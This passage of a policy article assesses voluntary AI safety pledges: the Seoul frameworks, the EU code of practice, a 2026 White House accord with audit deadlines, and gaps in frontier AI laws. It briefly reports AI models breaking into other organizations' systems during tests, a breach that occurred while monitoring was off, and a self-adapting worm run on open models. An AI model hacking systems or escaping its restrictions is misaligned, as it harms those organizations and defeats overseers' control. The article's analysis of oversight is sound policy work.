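The study also can't show that the pledge changed anyone's behavior. Every company met the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies advertise anyway. The original seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal practices were already closer to the commitments.

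### The frameworks promised in Seoul

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that 16 developers signed a more specific pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. The British government later added more organizations to its official list, bringing the total to 20.

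By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). The French developer Mistral is also missing from METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

A 60% success rate is respectable for a pledge without penalties, though some of the 12 companies that published a framework would have done so anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge can account for at most nine of the 12. The deadline probably had some effect, because companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

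The frameworks commit companies to much less than the pledge might suggest. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all 12 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

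These are harsh marks from a demanding benchmark that SaferAI helped design. Scoring involved judgment, and the study examined what the frameworks promised, not what companies did. The comparison among companies is more informative. A framework combining the best practices from across the 12 companies would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised far more without inventing new practices.

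Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions to the frameworks weakened commitments without a clear justification. The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain changes in their approach, "including their reasons, through public updates" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). SB 53 has since legally required large developers to provide such explanations, which is a modest advantage over the pledge.

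Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one company relaxes its safeguards, the others can then argue that relaxing theirs adds little risk.

### How a voluntary scheme can attract weak performers

The chemical industry tried self-regulation decades earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 the main US chemical trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care. Member companies promised to follow codes of practice on issues such as pollution and plant safety. In its first decade, the program did not require independent checks, and the association did not expel companies that broke the codes.

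King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied about 1,500 US chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, comparing each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. Once in the program, members improved no faster than other companies, and by some estimates more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, using data up to 2001, later estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

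The figures need careful interpretation because the association required its members to adopt Responsible Care. Some companies may have joined for the association's lobbying or contacts rather than for the program. That could explain why weak performers joined, but not why they failed to improve.

A scheme without checks can attract companies that don't meet its standard and put off those that do. Suppose membership is worth $10 million to a company with a poor reputation that falls short of the standard, and $2 million to a company that customers already trust and that meets it. The paperwork costs each company $3 million, and meeting the standard would cost the first another $15 million. If nobody checks, the first company gains $7 million by joining without complying, while the second would lose $1 million by joining.

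- **Without checks,** the poor performer joins, ignores the standard and gains $7 million. The good performer would lose $1 million, so it stays out.
- **With audits and expulsion,** the poor performer would lose $8 million by joining. Membership now shows that a company is safe, so it might be worth $5 million to the good performer, which joins and gains $2 million.

AI companies have not clearly followed this pattern. The early signatories of the 2023 commitments scored higher than the later ones, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the top six. But the scores are based on disclosure, and large companies with policy departments are likely to do well at that. The White House accord of September 2026 most resembles early Responsible Care. It came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Those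 companies had a particular need to reassure people, but any serious scheme would have to include them anyway.

### What signing the EU code is worth

The EU's code of practice avoids part of this problem because a company that doesn't sign is still subject to the AI Act. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

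Signatories got less paperwork, the prospect of lighter scrutiny and time to adjust. The Commission said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. In return, signatories with systemic-risk models must write a safety framework that meets set criteria and give it to the AI Office. They must also normally use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The chapter that sets these requirements also contains the code's incident deadlines.

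A company that refuses to sign must still do most of what the code is about. For any general-purpose model, the Act requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
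- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

A company that hasn't signed the code must show in some other way that it does these things, and the Commission has suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the code. The code can therefore serve as a benchmark even for Meta. By refusing to sign, Meta keeps room to argue about details, such as whether a particular test is necessary.

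Conditional participation works here because the underlying duty is mandatory. Without the Act, signatories would get no legal benefit from the code, and their commitments would differ little from those they made in Seoul.

### The White House accord

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company leaders who signed the September accord with President Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

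Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, according to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He circulated a draft before the meeting, and Huang helped gather support. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code, and that refusal could affect how a regulator treated the company, but the accord Zuckerberg drafted had no penalties. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that neither company signed.

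The text is less than 400 words long. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
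2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

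The promise to monitor models during training is useful because OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The external audit goes beyond what either California or New York requires. But the auditor checks controls that the company designed for itself, and its reports go to the company's board. None of the four layers commits a company to publishing the findings, so customers and governments could know that an audit took place without learning the result.

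Musk said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). His description is not quite accurate, since the companies don't audit each other under the accord. In the same article, the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but he added that companies can't simply ignore such codes.

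Duball points out that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is important because the commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promises an audit but never arranges one may be deceiving them.

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

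| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

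Dates make the accord easier to check, because journalists can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor and which one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". But the commitments remain voluntary, and because no deadline applies to finishing an audit, a company could meet every date in the table before an auditor had examined any of its controls. The order is also odd, since companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will presumably use.

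### Who has joined which scheme

Which companies have joined varies considerably between schemes. The table shows whether each developer had joined by the date at the top of the column. Companies can sign the EU code at any time, so that column in particular may be out of date.

| Developer | Framework promised in Seoul (late 2025) | EU code (August 2025) | White House accord (September 2026) | US testing agreement (May 2026) | Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement (March 2025) |
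|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Published | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Published | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Published | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Published | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Published | No | Yes | No | No |
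| Mistral (France, many open models) | Promised but not published | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhipu and MiniMax (China, many open models) | Promised but not published | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba (China, many open models) | Did not sign | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had joined all of these schemes. They are also among the companies outsiders already know most about, partly because they disclose more. DeepSeek and Alibaba had joined none of them, and Zhipu and MiniMax had made one promise and not kept it.

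Microsoft's absence from the accord may not matter much, because it has published a framework, signed the EU code and agreed to let the US government test its models. Meta's lack of a testing agreement is more serious because Meta also hasn't signed the code. The US government has no standing arrangement to test Meta's models before release, and the EU has to rely on the Act alone.

The gap is largest for Chinese developers, partly because of which schemes the table includes. A Chinese company could not realistically sign an accord with the US president. Chinese law requires companies to register public generative AI services with the authorities, although those rules focus heavily on content. Outsiders can also do some testing of open-weight models without the company's help, and the US testing center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Neither registration nor outside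 testing shows foreign regulators how a Chinese company tests its models internally, or whether it has had an incident.

More schemes of the same type would do little to fill these gaps. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would probably join a sixth, and its organizers would report that most industry leaders had signed.

### Whom the laws miss

Laws can cover companies that would never volunteer, but only if those companies meet the legal definitions. The main AI laws define frontier developers by computing power and often by revenue, so they miss several groups that can cause or discover serious failures.

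SB 53's revenue threshold can exempt even a well-funded company from publishing a framework. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. The EU's rules on systemic risk have no revenue threshold.

Thresholds based on computing power can also miss efficient developers. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × the number of parameters used for each token × the number of tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

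6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek-V3 competed with the leading models of its time, but its training compute was only about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, while California's definition has no such exception.

**Companies that modify open models.** Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Removing a model's safeguards might take 10²¹, one ten-thousandth of that threshold. The rule sensibly exempts thousands of companies that make small changes, but a small change can make a model much more dangerous.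 The original developer may never find out, because people can run an open model on their own computers.

**Deployers** are organizations that use AI models in their own products or work. Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that RAISE doesn't equip New York to monitor risks from AI agents, open models or more efficient training. They report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of those downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments. They also cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such an attack wouldn't need a frontier developer's participation, so a law that applied only to frontier developers might not lead to a report.

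The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring those who deploy high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. But many agents that browse the web or write software wouldn't count as high-risk.

Two independent testers, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, had incidents while testing other organizations' models, and the main laws don't clearly require either tester to report them. The White House accord will create more independent testing. An auditor that discovers a serious failure will report it to the company's board committee, and the company will decide whether to tell anyone else.

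Matias and Zhang want regulators to consider how autonomous an AI system is, where people use it and which tools it controls, as well as how much computing power went into training. They also propose that every company involved in deploying a model report incidents, using systems that make reports easy to file. Their criteria fit the risk better than a computing threshold does, but they are harder to apply because reasonable people may disagree about how autonomous an agent is, whereas a developer can calculate how much computing power it used.

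A wider duty might produce fewer reports than expected. If one in a thousand of 200,000 agent tools caused a reportable incident each year, the state would receive 200 reports a year. Compliance would be a bigger problem, because many small deployers would not know about the duty or recognize an incident. Even hospitals, which have reporting systems and trained staff, miss most of the harm to patients.

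Different groups should therefore have different duties. Only companies that build very capable models need a detailed framework and a yearly audit. Deployers and testers could have only a duty to send a short report when an AI system attacks someone or escapes its restrictions. A company that removes safeguards from a capable open model and releases the result should probably have to test it first, however little computing power the change took.

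### Whether voluntary standards lead to better laws

Defenders of voluntary standards argue mainly that companies can update them quickly and that governments can later turn the best ones into law. Both arguments have some support.

The White House accord went from a dinner conversation to a signature in about a week, and companies agreed on deadlines 65 days later, which is faster than legislatures usually work. Companies invented safety frameworks before any law required them, and SB 53 and the EU code then adopted the idea. The legislators who wrote SB 53 could see that frameworks were practical because several companies already had one. The accord's final paragraph suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

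But companies can loosen their frameworks as quickly as they can tighten them, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had loosened theirs. The accord was agreed quickly partly because it left out the difficult decisions about how good the controls must be, how an auditor should test them and what happens if a company fails.

Voluntary safety commitments have a mixed record of leading to law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the Seoul pledges but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. California and the EU later adopted binding rules, but the US federal government did not. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues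 took effect. Three years later, the White House obtained another set of voluntary commitments. Duball describes this latest accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

A voluntary agreement can delay a law by making the problem seem less urgent. But Congress was already deadlocked, so nobody can say whether it would have acted without the accord. About a week before the signing, more than 20 governments, including Germany and Canada, said the most capable models should be required to undergo tests and outside review, according to New Vision. The US, the UK, China, Russia and France did not join them.

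Mandatory standards can keep most of the benefit of flexibility. A law could require every developer of highly capable models to meet a standard and undergo audits, and let a specialist body revise the technical details each year. The UK handled its open banking standard in roughly this way.

The task force may choose a weaker version. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such an organization could have the technical knowledge that legislators lack. To avoid repeating the early years of Responsible Care, it would need independent audits and the power to punish members. The law would also have to make membership compulsory, because otherwise a company facing punishment could leave.
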